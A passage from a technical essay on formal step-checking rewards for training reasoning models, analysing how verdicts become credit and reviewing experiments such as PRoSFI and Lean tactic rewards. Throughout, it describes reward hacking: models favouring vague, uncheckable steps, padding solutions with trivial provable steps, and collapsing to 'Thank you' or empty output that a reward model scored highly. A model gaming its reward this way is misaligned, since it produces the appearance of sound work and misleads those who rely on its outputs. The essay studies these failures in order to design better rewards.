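A pass is also weaker evidence than before, because it shows only that the reasoning holds given premises that a language model chose to make the step pass. Feng and colleagues give "the sky is purple" as an example of a premise that would pass the logical test but still be unacceptable. Their judge model accepted between 84% and 93% of the common-sense premises, depending on the dataset, so a fair number were doubtful. The same method could work in Lean, with the common knowledge written as hypotheses, but each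 added hypothesis would create another chance of a false pass.

### When it pays to be vague

A model in training partly controls whether its steps can be checked. It could write "$f(3) = 17$", which is easy to state in Lean, or "$f$ takes a fairly large value here", which is not. The calculation below, which is original and unpublished, shows when a reward favors the second sentence.

Suppose that a step without a formal statement earns $u$. A formalized step earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Correct steps pass with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$. If the model is right about a claim with probability $p$, stating it in checkable form earns on average

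$$pa + (1-p)b.$$

Vague wording earns more if $u > pa + (1-p)b$, which (as long as $a > b$) is the same as

$$p < \frac{u - b}{a - b}.$$

Take $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.05$, the pass rates from the earlier constructed example:

| Reward for an unformalized step ($u$) | Vague wording pays if the model's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | never pays |
| 0.2 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.65 | 80% |
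| 0.8 | 100% |

With $u = 0.5$, a vague step gets a higher expected reward than a checkable claim whenever the model has less than a 60% chance of getting the claim right. With $u = 0.8$, the vague step's expected reward is always higher, except when the model is certain to be right, where the two are equal. With $u = 0$, vagueness never gives an advantage, but a genuine plan or a sound geometric argument gets the same reward as a refuted claim.

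This requires no planning by the model, because training samples both kinds of sentence many times and reinforces the kind that earns more. Checking the final answer provides some protection, because a solution that is vague about everything will often get the answer wrong. It helps least with steps that the answer doesn't depend on.

The calculation also shows that no single value of $u$ is neutral across subjects. Suppose correct geometry steps pass only 30% of the time, even when they are stated faithfully in Lean. A checkable geometry claim then has an expected reward of at most 0.3, so with $u = 0.5$ the model gets more reward for vague wording even if it is certain to be right. A stronger prover would raise $a$ and so make clear statements more rewarding.

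### What the reward can do with an unchecked step

One option is to count an untranslatable step as a failure. Feng and colleagues do this, so one such step makes the whole solution invalid, although their system still checks the remaining steps. This removes the reward for vagueness, but it may also reject every solution that begins with a plan. Strictness makes more sense for selecting training examples from a large supply, where rejecting a good solution wastes only the computation used to produce it. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using solutions that had passed instead of randomly chosen ones raised accuracy from 78.5% to 79.7% on BioASQ and from 47.3% to 51.1% on ProofWriter.

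**A step that cannot be formalized can be counted as a success.** Guo and colleagues do this for declarations, which always get a green mark. One of the baselines in *VeriCoT* applies a milder version to steps based on a document or on common knowledge, which pass unless they contradict something. This is reasonable for real plans and definitions, and it doesn't discourage a model from explaining what it is doing. As a general training rule it would be a bad idea, because $u = 1$ is higher than the expected reward for any checkable claim, so the model would always gain by being vague. The model could also pad its solutions. If six of eight claims pass, the solution scores 75%, but adding four restatements of the problem that count as successes raises the score to 10 out of 12, or 83%.

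**One option is to give the step a neutral value.** Wang and colleagues label a check "inconclusive" if the prover runs out of time or the Lean statement isn't faithful enough to the step. In *HERMES*, Ospanov and colleagues have the model itself check the step and proceed cautiously when a check ends without a proof or a disproof. Both systems use verdicts to assess or guide reasoning, so they don't need to turn "inconclusive" into a number.

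Wang and colleagues also tested a looser standard that counted less faithful Lean statements as evidence. With GPT-5.4, their system's accuracy at locating the first error in olympiad-style proofs fell from 81.4% to 70.9%, slightly below the 72.3% the model achieved by reading the proofs directly. With the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 70.9%, still far above the 53.7% for direct reading.

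In a training reward, "neutral" has to become a number. Ali and colleagues ask the model to write each step in prose and, optionally, as a formal statement. The solver judges the formal statements, and from its results they calculate three scores: one for new deductions ($r_{\text{novel}}$), one for agreement between the steps and the final answer ($r_{\text{consistency}}$) and one for contradictions ($r_{\text{contra}}$). Together these make up the process part of the reward:

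$$r_{\text{proc}} = 0.40\,r_{\text{novel}} + 0.30\,r_{\text{consistency}} - 0.15\,r_{\text{contra}}.$$

Steps written only in prose can't contribute a new deduction or trigger the contradiction penalty. If the model's version of the clues contradicts itself, the reward omits $r_{\text{proc}}$. A correctly formatted solution with the right answer then earns 0.85, compared with at most 1.55 when the solver can check the reasoning. A solution with a wrong answer earns at most 0.60. Missing checks therefore lower the reward, but a correctly formatted solution with the right answer always earns more than one with good formal steps and a wrong answer. The solver checks each statement separately, but GRPO receives only one reward for the whole solution.

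Training could leave the tokens of unchecked steps out of the loss, so that it neither reinforces nor discourages them. Neither SPRING nor the reward of Chen and colleagues does this for single steps. Leaving plans out seems the fairest way to treat them, because a fixed value such as 0.5 discourages a step when the average reward is higher and reinforces it when the average is lower.

But leaving steps out doesn't remove the incentive to be vague. Suppose training compares each checked step with the average checked step, and the model is right 90% of the time. A claim it has an 85% chance of getting right then has a below-average expected reward, so training discourages it. A vague sentence in its place avoids this penalty. In the calculation above, $u$ is now the average reward, and training favors vagueness for any claim the model is less likely than average to get right.

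**A learned model can judge the steps that can't be formalized.** *Safe* does this in effect by combining Lean's verdicts with the score of a process reward model that reads the prose. In the system by Wang and colleagues, if there is no reliable evidence against any step, a language model weighs all the check results and decides whether the proof has an error. This avoids a fixed value for $u$, because a good judge can tell a useful plan from an evasive claim. It also brings back the weakness that formal checking was meant to remove, because the learned model would be the only judge of the steps Lean can't check. A model in training could gain by moving its doubtful claims into those steps.

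**Asking for a finer step** is the natural treatment for leaps. Wang and colleagues have a language model split steps into transitions and tell it to preserve the original conclusions, cases and numbers, even if they are wrong. Some transitions need more than one check. For example, "Since $n$ is even, it is enough to prove the claim for $n = 2k$" states a fact and changes the goal. Their system checks separately that $n$ is even and that proving the new goal is enough, because otherwise the second check could assume without proof that $n$ is even.

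Splitting the steps made a larger difference than any other component tested. Without it, accuracy on the olympiad-style proofs fell from 81.4% to 60.9% with GPT-5.4 and from 74.0% to 62.3% with Qwen3.5-9B. Splitting also adds cost, and the rewriting model may fill a gap the original left open. In training, that could reward a model for an argument it never gave. It would be safer to have the model being trained supply the missing detail, as long as the reward applies to the revised text.

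Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues discard proofs whose first failure lies in the formalization, not the mathematics. This keeps many mistaken labels out of the data, but someone must work out why the check failed, which *ProofGap* (2026) describes as difficult when the check covers a whole proof. Discarding also changes which proofs remain, and losses would be heaviest in the subjects Lean handles worst. If every step had an independent 10% chance of causing a discard, about 65% of ten-step proofs would be lost. During reinforcement learning, a model could also avoid penalties by writing steps that get the whole sample discarded.

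Chen and colleagues require every step to be checkable. The model must write a formal conclusion for each step, and it loses most of the reward if any step is unverified. The last conclusion must also match the statement the problem asks about, so a list of true but irrelevant steps can't earn full reward. This suits their logic problems, which already have good formal versions. In ordinary mathematics, the rule would exclude many sound arguments, and the formal conclusions could still leave out part of the reasoning.

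Steps fail to formalize for different reasons, and no single treatment works for all of them. It would be sensible to leave plans out of the loss, retry failed translations, request more detail when a step skips intermediate reasoning, and give little or no reward to claims that still can't be checked. But this requires sorting the steps by type, and if a language model does the sorting, training will favor claims that look like plans.

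### Drift toward what the checker can handle

Such a reward can change even a model that never writes vague steps. If the model can solve a problem correctly in two ways, and the steps of one pass more often, training will shift it toward that one.

For example, take the theorem that an angle in a semicircle is a right angle. The classical proof draws a line from the center of the circle and compares angles in two isosceles triangles. A proof with coordinates puts the ends of the diameter at $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ and the third point at $(x, y)$. The angle is a right angle if the following expression is zero:

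```lean
example (x y : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 = 1) :
    (x + 1) * (x - 1) + y ^ 2 = 0 := by
  nlinarith
```

Both proofs are correct, but the one with coordinates is much easier to translate into Lean. A preference for coordinates may be harmless here, or even useful, since calculations are easy for people to check too. But on other problems the geometric argument may be shorter or explain more, or there may be no manageable calculation. A model could lose some of its ability to reason without calculations even if its pass rate didn't drop. Training only on problems that suit the checker would have a similar effect, since the model would get less practice in other subjects.

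One could measure this drift by giving a model the same problems before and after training and counting changes in its topics, methods and wording. None of the systems described here was tested this way, but two provide indirect evidence.

Ali and colleagues compared three versions of their reward on ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about matching people to houses and other attributes. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter model:

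| | Neither novelty reward nor contradiction penalty | Contradiction penalty only | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 66.1% | 61.4% | 73.7% |
| Steps per solved puzzle | 34.8 | 35.2 | 22.4 |
| Formal statements the solver could read, solved puzzles | 69% | 92% | 98% |
| Formal statements the solver could read, unsolved puzzles | 61% | 76% | 99% |

The novelty score rewards a step only if it follows from the clues and adds something to the earlier steps. Restated clues and statements that are true for every puzzle of the same kind get no reward. With this reward, solutions became about a third shorter and the model solved more puzzles. This seems to partly solve the padding problem, at least where a solver can decide whether a deduction is new.

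The reward clearly affected how much of the model's formal writing the solver could parse, as the training intended, and on puzzles like these the change is an improvement. However, the percentages cover only the formal statements, so they wouldn't show whether the model had moved its uncertain reasoning into the prose.

The other evidence comes from Feng and colleagues, who showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet why its solutions had failed and asked it to revise them. On ProofWriter, the share that passed rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, while the share of right answers fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. About 78% of the additional solutions that passed had the right answer, barely above the rate for all solutions. The figure was 84% on SARA, also close to the overall rate, and 93% on BioASQ, well above it. The share of steps with translation problems stayed about the same, so revision mostly repaired missing support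 and contradictions.

Further training the 7-billion-parameter model to prefer solutions that pass to ones that fail raised its pass rate from 22.9% to 26.8% on BioASQ and from 23.2% to 27.8% on ProofWriter. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 79.7% to 79.4% on BioASQ and from 51.1% to 51.8% on ProofWriter. The model may have learned to reason more carefully in ways that don't affect the answer, or it may have learned to write in a style the checker accepts. To find out which, people would have to read a sample of its solutions from before and after this training, including the steps the checker couldn't translate.

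## How step verdicts become credit

Training requires numerical rewards, so a rule must convert the step verdicts into numbers. The rule determines how much reward a proved step receives, whether one failed step makes the whole solution count as failed, and which tokens to penalize for a failure. Changing the rule can reverse the ranking of two solutions even when their verdicts stay the same.

### Valid steps and useful steps

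A step can deserve credit because it follows from what came before, or because it brings the model closer to the right answer. Credit for validity looks backward, and credit for progress looks forward. To put a number on progress, let $V_k$ be the probability that the model reaches the right answer after its first $k$ steps. The forward-looking credit for step $k$ is then

$$V_k - V_{k-1}.$$

Lean checks only whether a step is valid. In the fraction problem, a model that has reached $5x = 6x - 14$ might double both sides and write $10x = 12x - 28$. `linarith` proves this, so the step gets full backward-looking credit. But the model is no closer to $x = 14$, so the step's forward-looking credit is about zero.

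Conversely, a wrong step can earn positive credit if it contains a good idea. Suppose a model has to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and starts adding them one at a time, which gives it a 30% chance of getting the total right. Then it writes, "Pair the first number with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. Each pair adds up to 100." Each pair adds up to 101, so Lean refutes the step. But pairing is the right method, and the model may well correct the error when it writes out $1 + 100$. If its chance of success rises to 80%, the wrong step earns a forward-looking credit of 0.5.

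Rewarding only validity would teach a model to write safe steps that don't advance the solution, while rewarding only progress would teach it that false statements are fine if they lead to a right answer. An outcome reward already gives some credit for progress, because over many samples the steps that tend to precede right answers get higher advantages than other steps. This is a good reason to keep the outcome reward alongside the step verdicts.

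Papers don't always distinguish a step's correctness from its chance of leading to a correct final answer. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) defines a process reward model as one that estimates whether each step is correct, but its training labels come from sampled continuations, as in *Math-Shepherd*, so they reflect that chance instead. Results with such a model are therefore only indirect evidence about rewards based on Lean, which checks the step itself.

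### Two solutions and four scores

Consider two constructed solutions with five steps each. Solution A has an arithmetic slip in step 2, and its other steps follow correctly from the wrong number. Solution B is sound until its last step, which is wrong, and its third step is an appeal to symmetry that the translator can't express in Lean. Let $v_k$ be 1 for a proved step, 0 for a failed one and, for this example, 0.5 for an unchecked one. The verdicts are

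$$A: 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 \qquad\qquad B: 1, 1, 0.5, 1, 0.$$

Here are four ways to turn $n$ verdicts into one reward, where $j$ is the first failed step (or $n+1$ if no step fails):

| Rule | Formula | A | B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps or nothing | 1 if every $v_k = 1$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | tie |
| Share of steps passed | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} v_k$ | 0.80 | 0.70 | A |
| Lowest step score | $\min(v_1, \dots, v_n)$ | 0 | 0 | tie |
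| Credit up to the first error | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k<j} v_k$ | 0.20 | 0.70 | B |

GRPO makes these differences larger. If A and B are the only two answers in the group, scoring by the share of steps passed gives every token in A an advantage of $+1$ and every token in B $-1$. Scoring by credit up to the first error reverses the signs.

One reason to stop at the first error is that the later passes in solution A may be worth very little. Steps 3 to 5 had a false arithmetic statement among their premises, so they might have passed regardless of their content. On the other hand, the share of steps passed gives a model credit for reasoning carefully after a single slip.

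The lowest-score and all-or-nothing rules give the same result here because both solutions contain a failed step. If the last step of B had been correct, B's lowest score would have been 0.5, from the unchecked step, but the all-or-nothing rule would still have given B no credit. Chen and colleagues use a rule close to all-or-nothing, which is more reasonable in their system because every step has to be checkable.

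### A separate advantage for each step

All four rules produce a single number for the solution, so basic GRPO would still treat its good and bad steps alike. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO with process supervision. A process reward model scores every step of every answer in the group. If $r_{i,k}$ is the score for step $k$ of answer $i$ and $\mathbf{R}$ is the collection of all these scores, the normalized score is

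$$\tilde r_{i,k} = \frac{r_{i,k} - \operatorname{mean}(\mathbf{R})}{\operatorname{std}(\mathbf{R})},$$

and every token in step $k$ gets the advantage

$$\hat A_{i,k} = \sum_{m \ge k} \tilde r_{i,m}.$$

The sum runs over the step itself and all the steps after it. For solutions A and B, the ten verdicts have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.40:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
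|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, normalized score | 0.62 | −1.86 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| A, advantage | 0.62 | 0.00 | 1.86 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| B, normalized score | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.62 | 0.62 | −1.86 |
| B, advantage | −0.62 | −1.24 | −1.86 | −1.24 | −1.86 |

The wrong step in A gets an advantage of zero because the scores of the three passing steps after it cancel its own bad score. In B, the three proved steps all get negative advantages. Credit therefore varies by step but doesn't follow each step's own verdict. The method treats a step as partly responsible for everything that follows, which makes sense for forward-looking credit but is odd when the scores measure validity. Using the normalized score as the advantage would instead penalize the steps that failed.

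*DeepSeekMath* reports that process supervision did better than outcome supervision on two benchmarks with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The step scores came from a learned model. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* later tested similarly normalized step rewards with a different training algorithm, PPO, and they did worse than training on final answers alone. Accuracy on MATH was 29.7% after two passes through the training data and 12.4% after five, compared with 30.6% for final answers alone.

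### Why summed rewards lead to padding

If every proved step earns 1 and training adds up the rewards, the four-step solution to the fraction problem earns 4. Adding the steps "$14 = 14$" and "$14 + 0 = 14$" raises this to 6, and a model can keep adding such steps until it reaches the length limit. Lean's kernel doesn't prevent this, because the added steps are true and easy to prove.

The same 2024 experiments show how quickly this can happen with a learned reward model. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model solved 24.9% of MATH problems before training. When the reward was the sum of the step scores plus a reward for the final answer, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the data. One solution began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97, and continued with steps of one word or an emoji. These later steps scored as low as 0.12,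 but each score was above zero and so added to the total, which reached 146.42.

Dividing by the number of steps limits the total, but trivial steps still raise the average, as do restatements when they count as successes. Adding five trivial steps would raise solution A from 0.80 to 0.90, and with enough of them the average approaches 1. In tests on artificially padded solutions, both normalizing by length and applying a fixed penalty per step could still give a higher score to a solution that repeated its last sentence often enough than to the correct solution without the repetition.

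Two other remedies from the same paper worked better. One of them, called Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

$$r'_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0).$$

With Lean verdicts and $\eta = 1$, Clip gives a proved step 0 and a failed step $-1$, so padding a solution with extra steps can't raise its score. However, an empty solution also scores 0, the highest possible score, so Clip needs an outcome reward to make the model attempt the problem.

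The other remedy, Delta, rewards each step before the last with its own score minus the score of the next step. Training sums these differences from step $k$ onward, which cancels every score except step $k$'s own, $r_k$. Each step before the last is thus credited with its own score plus the reward for the final answer, however many steps follow. The last step gets only the reward for the final answer. With Lean verdicts as the scores, Delta would come close to crediting each step for its own verdict.

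Training with Clip and Delta together reached 31.4% on MATH, compared with 30.6% when rewarding only final answers. The gain is small, but the same kind of reward model had cut accuracy to 11.2% when training simply added up its scores.

### The minimum rule

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replace the sum with a minimum. They point out that people who use a process reward model to choose among solutions often judge a solution by its worst step, whereas reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards. If step $w$ has the lowest score, their method gives step $t$ the return

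$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

The return is the total credit for a step before training subtracts a baseline. Steps before the worst one get the same score as it does because they led up to it, and later steps get no credit because they can't change the minimum score.

If a proved step scores $+1$, an unchecked one 0 and a failed one $-1$, a sum would give the wrong second step in solution A a return of $+2$, because three proved steps follow it. The minimum rule gives steps 1 and 2 a return of $-1$ and the rest 0. In solution B, the minimum rule gives all five steps $-1$ because of a mistake in the last one, although the other four didn't fail.

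In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smooth version, which multiplies each score by a weight that is much larger for low scores:

$$r^*_k = \frac{e^{-r_k/T}}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} e^{-r_m/T}}\, r_k.$$

They then add up the new scores as usual. When $T$ is small, nearly all the weight falls on the worst step. If all $n$ steps score 1, each new score is $1/n$, so the total is 1 regardless of the number of steps.

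In one experiment, researchers trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it in reinforcement learning with about 8,000 MATH problems. With summed rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 its average score on five benchmarks had dropped to around 30, from 39.5 before training. Summing the rewards had raised the probability of "thinking" steps, which the reward model scored highly, and lowered the probability of solution attempts, where mistakes occur, so Qwen learned to plan without solving anything.

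With the minimum rule, training on the reward model's scores alone reached an average of 49.3, against 48.3 for final answers alone. Combining the scores with reference answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3. Most of that improvement comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the combination scored 82.5 and the other two methods 60.0. On the other four benchmarks, all three averages lie between 45.3 and 46.0. The combination also beat final answers alone with two other starting models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points. The clearest advantage of step scores was speed, since training on them reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps.

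Under the minimum rule, a model can gain by writing fewer steps, because each step is another chance to fail. If each correct step has an independent 80% chance of passing, a correct solution passes completely 33% of the time with five steps and 64% with two. Cheng and colleagues saw a model shrink its solutions to one enormous step for a different reason. One way of calculating the baseline penalized solutions with more steps, so they calculated it per token instead. Merging steps would be especially harmful with Lean, because checking one enormous step tests little more than the final answer.

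Without reference answers, their training still failed eventually. From about step 270, the model began to write "Thank you" or nothing at all, which the reward model scored highly. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes how trained models exploit reward models without becoming more accurate, either by writing many correct but unnecessary steps or by writing extremely few. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still lists overly short reasoning and meaningless repetition among the common forms of reward hacking.

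### Shaping without changing the goal

Reinforcement learning had this problem long before language models. In the 1990s, two researchers rewarded a program for riding a bicycle toward a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the start and collected the reward on every lap (Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides).

The slides present a solution by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They assign a potential $\Phi(s)$ to every state $s$ and add to the ordinary reward only the change in potential from one state to the next:

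$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. For a written solution it is natural to set $\gamma = 1$. A state is then the problem together with the steps so far, and the added rewards for a whole solution come to

$$\Phi(s_{\text{end}}) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because all the potentials in between cancel. If $\Phi(s_{\text{end}}) = 0$, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every solution to the problem, so no solution gains on another. The best policy with the added reward is therefore the best policy without it. The condition is that one potential function applies to all solutions and, when $\gamma = 1$, that the potential is zero at the end.

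A reward based on step verdicts can easily violate this condition. Let $\Phi$ be the number of proved steps so far. Each proved step then adds 1 to the reward, as in the plain sum, but when the solution ends, the potential has to return to zero, which subtracts everything the proved steps added. If the training program leaves out this subtraction, the model can again increase its reward by padding the solution with extra provable steps.

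The theorem also means that potential-based shaping can't favor sound reasoning over unsound reasoning that an outcome reward scores equally. Under an outcome reward, the solution to the fraction problem with two cancelling slips is as good as the sound one, and adding a potential leaves them equal. In basic GRPO, shaping would have no effect, because it adds the same amount to every answer in the group and the method subtracts the group's mean. Potential-based shaping is useful for getting to right answers sooner, in methods that give steps different credit. To penalize invalid reasoning even when the answer is right, the reward has to change which policy is best.

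Klassen notes that a good potential approximates the value of a state under the best policy. For a written solution with an outcome reward, that value is the chance of reaching the right answer. The number of proved steps is a poor substitute, because a step like "$10x = 12x - 28$" raises the count without making the right answer more likely.

### Step credit for Lean tactics

Kim and Yun tested step credit with a model that writes its steps as Lean tactics. Lean runs each proof and reports where errors occur. The verdicts are unusually reliable because the steps don't have to be translated into Lean first.

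For each theorem, the model writes four proofs. A proof $Y_i$ gets $g(Y_i) = 1$ if Lean accepts it and 0 otherwise. If $j$ is the position of the first tactic with an error, tactic $k$ gets the score

$$\varphi_{i,k} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the whole proof passes} \\ -0.05 & \text{if the proof fails and } k < j \\ -0.10 & \text{if the proof fails and } k \ge j. \end{cases}$$

Kim and Yun count every tactic after the first error as wrong, because the model wrote it to continue a proof that already contained an error. They call this first-error propagation.

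The tactic's advantage is its score minus the share of the four proofs that passed. Training adds this to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only at the tactic's first token. That token is usually part of the tactic's name, such as `intro` or `apply`, so it largely determines what the step will do.

Suppose one of the four proofs passes. The ordinary advantages are 1.73 for the successful proof and $-0.58$ for the others. At the first token of a tactic, the total advantage is 2.48 in the successful proof, $-0.88$ before the error in a failed proof, and $-0.93$ from the error onward. The scheme therefore penalizes a valid tactic in a failed proof almost as heavily as the tactic that caused the error. If all four proofs fail, basic GRPO provides no learning signal, but the tactic scores still provide small penalties of $-0.05$ and $-0.10$.

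Kim and Yun trained two 7-billion-parameter provers on 10,000 examples and tested them on miniF2F and on ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics. The table shows the percentage of theorems for which the model found a proof within 32 or 64 attempts:

| | miniF2F, 32 | miniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, before training | 55.9 | 56.7 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
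| Outcome reward only | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Outcome and tactic rewards | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, before training | 54.9 | 57.2 | 16.8 | 17.7 |
| Outcome reward only | 55.3 | 57.4 | 16.8 | 17.6 |
| Outcome and tactic rewards | 56.3 | 57.8 | 17.6 | 18.5 |

Adding tactic rewards to the outcome reward helped in seven of the eight comparisons and made no difference in the other. The gains were at most 1.4 points, and the standard deviations of these results ranged from 0.3 to 1.0, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any single gain. With tactic rewards alone, STP-Lean proved 56.8% of miniF2F within 64 attempts, compared with 57.9% with the outcome reward alone. The average proof length stayed about the same under all three rewards, so there was no sign of padding.

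The other experiments, all with STP-Lean, show which choices mattered:

| | miniF2F, 32 | miniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| Credit on all tokens of a tactic | 56.3 | 57.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| Credit on the last token | 56.7 | 57.5 | 17.2 | 17.7 |
| No first-error propagation | 56.4 | 58.2 | 17.4 | 18.3 |
| Summed returns | 55.3 | 57.5 | 18.1 | 18.6 |
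| Same penalty before and after the error | 57.7 | 58.7 | 17.6 | 18.1 |

In the last row, every tactic in a failed proof gets the same penalty, so the scores contain no information about where the error was. They only add an extra reward for the whole proof, placed on the first token of each tactic. On miniF2F, this version did about as well as the full method, better with 32 attempts and worse with 64, so the improvement there seems to come mostly from the extra weight on first tokens. Locating the error appears to help on ProofNet, where the full method was ahead by about one point.

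Kim and Yun also relate their scores to potential-based shaping, but explicitly don't claim its guarantee. Their construction works backward from the end of each proof, so the starting potential depends on the proof that follows. Two proofs of the same theorem start from the same state but would generally need different potentials there, which the shaping theorem doesn't allow.

Even a perfect verdict on a tactic doesn't measure whether the tactic helps finish the proof. In one failed attempt at an olympiad problem about a function $f$ on the whole numbers, the model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the given equation, simplified the results and called `omega`, which couldn't finish the proof. The substitutions were valid but didn't help, yet only `omega` received the larger penalty. A valid tactic can also make the goal unprovable. If the goal is "$p$ or $q$" and only $q$ is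 true, Lean accepts the tactic `left`, which commits the proof to $p$, and some later tactic gets the blame.

With prose, first-error propagation would have a further problem. When Lean reports an error in a tactic, that tactic really has failed, but a translated step can fail because of the translator or the prover. Take a correct ten-step solution whose steps each pass with an independent chance of 80%. The share of steps passed would credit it with 80% on average. If all credit stops at the first failure, the expected number of credited steps is

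$$\sum_{k=1}^{10} 0.8^k \approx 3.6,$$

so the rule would mark nearly two thirds of a correct solution as wrong. Kim and Yun leave open how to design such rewards for long reasoning in prose. Their results show that step credit can help a little when nothing has to be translated.

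## What happened when models were trained on step checks

Few groups have used formal checks to train a model that reasons in prose. Chen and colleagues ran the fullest experiment, using a method they call PRoSFI (process reward over structured formal intermediates). A prover checks every step of a solution, and then the whole solution gets one reward.

### How PRoSFI works

The model in training is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters. It first reasons in prose and then writes a list of records, one for each step. In one of their problems, Hattie has moral courage, everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles, and Hattie gains community respect if she stands up for hers. The question is whether "Hattie does not gain community respect" is true or false. The trained model's first record is:

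```json
{
  "id": "s1",
  "dependencies": ["h₃", "h₄"],
  "conclusion": "stands_up_for_principles Hattie",
  "rule": "Universal Instantiation + Modus Ponens"
}
```

`h₃` is the premise about Hattie's courage, and `h₄` is the one about courageous people in general. Later steps can refer to this one by its identifier, `s1`. A second record combines `s1` with the remaining premise and concludes that the statement in the question is false. The identifier of the last record is also the model's answer.

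A program turns each record into a small theorem with the dependencies as hypotheses. In Lean, the first one looks roughly like this:

```lean
example (Person : Type) (Hattie : Person)
    (courage standsUp : Person → Prop)
    (h₃ : courage Hattie)
    (h₄ : ∀ x, courage x → standsUp x) :
    standsUp Hattie := by
  exact h₄ Hattie h₃
```

Tactics such as `aesop` and `simp` can usually prove steps this small. The program can also send the steps to Z3, to a similar logic program called Prover9, or to a language-model prover. None of these methods checks whether the model named the right rule.

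The reward for a solution is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1.0 & \text{if the answer is right and every step passes} \\ 0.3 & \text{if the answer is right but some step fails} \\ 0.1 & \text{if the answer is wrong but the format is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Training uses GRPO with eight solutions per problem. Suppose all eight have the right answer but only one passes every check. An outcome reward would score them equally, so every advantage would be zero. With PRoSFI, the advantage is about 2.65 for the verified solution and −0.38 for each of the other seven. This difference matters more as the model improves. Once the model is right 91% of the time, at least 47% of groups would have eight right answers and provide no training signal under an outcome reward.

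If no solution in a group passes every check, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right (0.3) or wrong (0.1), much as an outcome reward does. So the model can learn from its answers before it produces a verified solution.

The steps themselves get no separate credit, so nothing in the training update identifies a faulty one.

### Right answers and sound reasoning

Chen and colleagues trained the model on 769 problems from ProverQA, a collection of logic problems in which a language model writes the story and a logic program guarantees the answer. They left out problems whose answer is "uncertain", so every remaining answer is true or false. Training took 960 updates and about 14 hours on eight GPUs. If each update used 64 problems, the model wrote nearly half a million solutions in that time, so checking can't have slowed training much. It helped that the steps were easy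 to prove and that the checks ran only after the model had finished writing.

The model wrote 16 solutions to each of 64 hard problems from ProverQA and 128 even harder ones generated for the test (the "extra" set). A solution counts as sound if its answer is right and a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judges its reasoning valid.

| Percentage of solutions | Right, hard | Sound, hard | Right, extra | Sound, extra |
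|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.0 | 9.0 | | |
| Outcome reward | 91.3 | 22.0 | 87.0 | 11.9 |
| PRoSFI | 93.0 | 76.1 | 91.9 | 56.1 |

On the hard set, the outcome reward doubled the share of right answers, but only 24% of those answers came with sound reasoning, compared with 82% for PRoSFI. The two rewards differed by 1.7 points in right answers, about one problem out of 64, so this is best read as a tie. On the extra set, PRoSFI was also ahead on right answers, by five points.

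The unsound solutions often contain plausible shortcuts. In one, the model starts from the premise that Miracle is community-oriented, infers that she isn't self-centered, treats this as meaning that she is selfless, and skips the premises that settle the question. In another, it concludes that Alvaro overcame a challenge because he was motivated, which doesn't follow from the premises.

With only two possible answers, bad reasoning often ends in the right one, and an outcome reward reinforces it. The gap between right answers and sound reasoning should be smaller when answers are harder to guess. Knights and Knaves puzzles give some support for this. Each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver has to work out who is which from what they say. With eight people there are 256 possible answers. Chen and colleagues trained separate models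 on puzzles with three to seven people and tested them on two to eight:

| People in the puzzle | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, outcome reward (%) | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.1 | 98.7 | 95.1 | 94.3 |
| Right, PRoSFI (%) | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 97.4 |
| Sound, outcome reward (%) | 64.8 | 68.6 | 69.1 | 61.8 | 56.1 | 53.9 | 47.9 |
| Sound, PRoSFI (%) | 86.6 | 90.3 | 90.5 | 90.4 | 91.0 | 86.3 | 80.9 |

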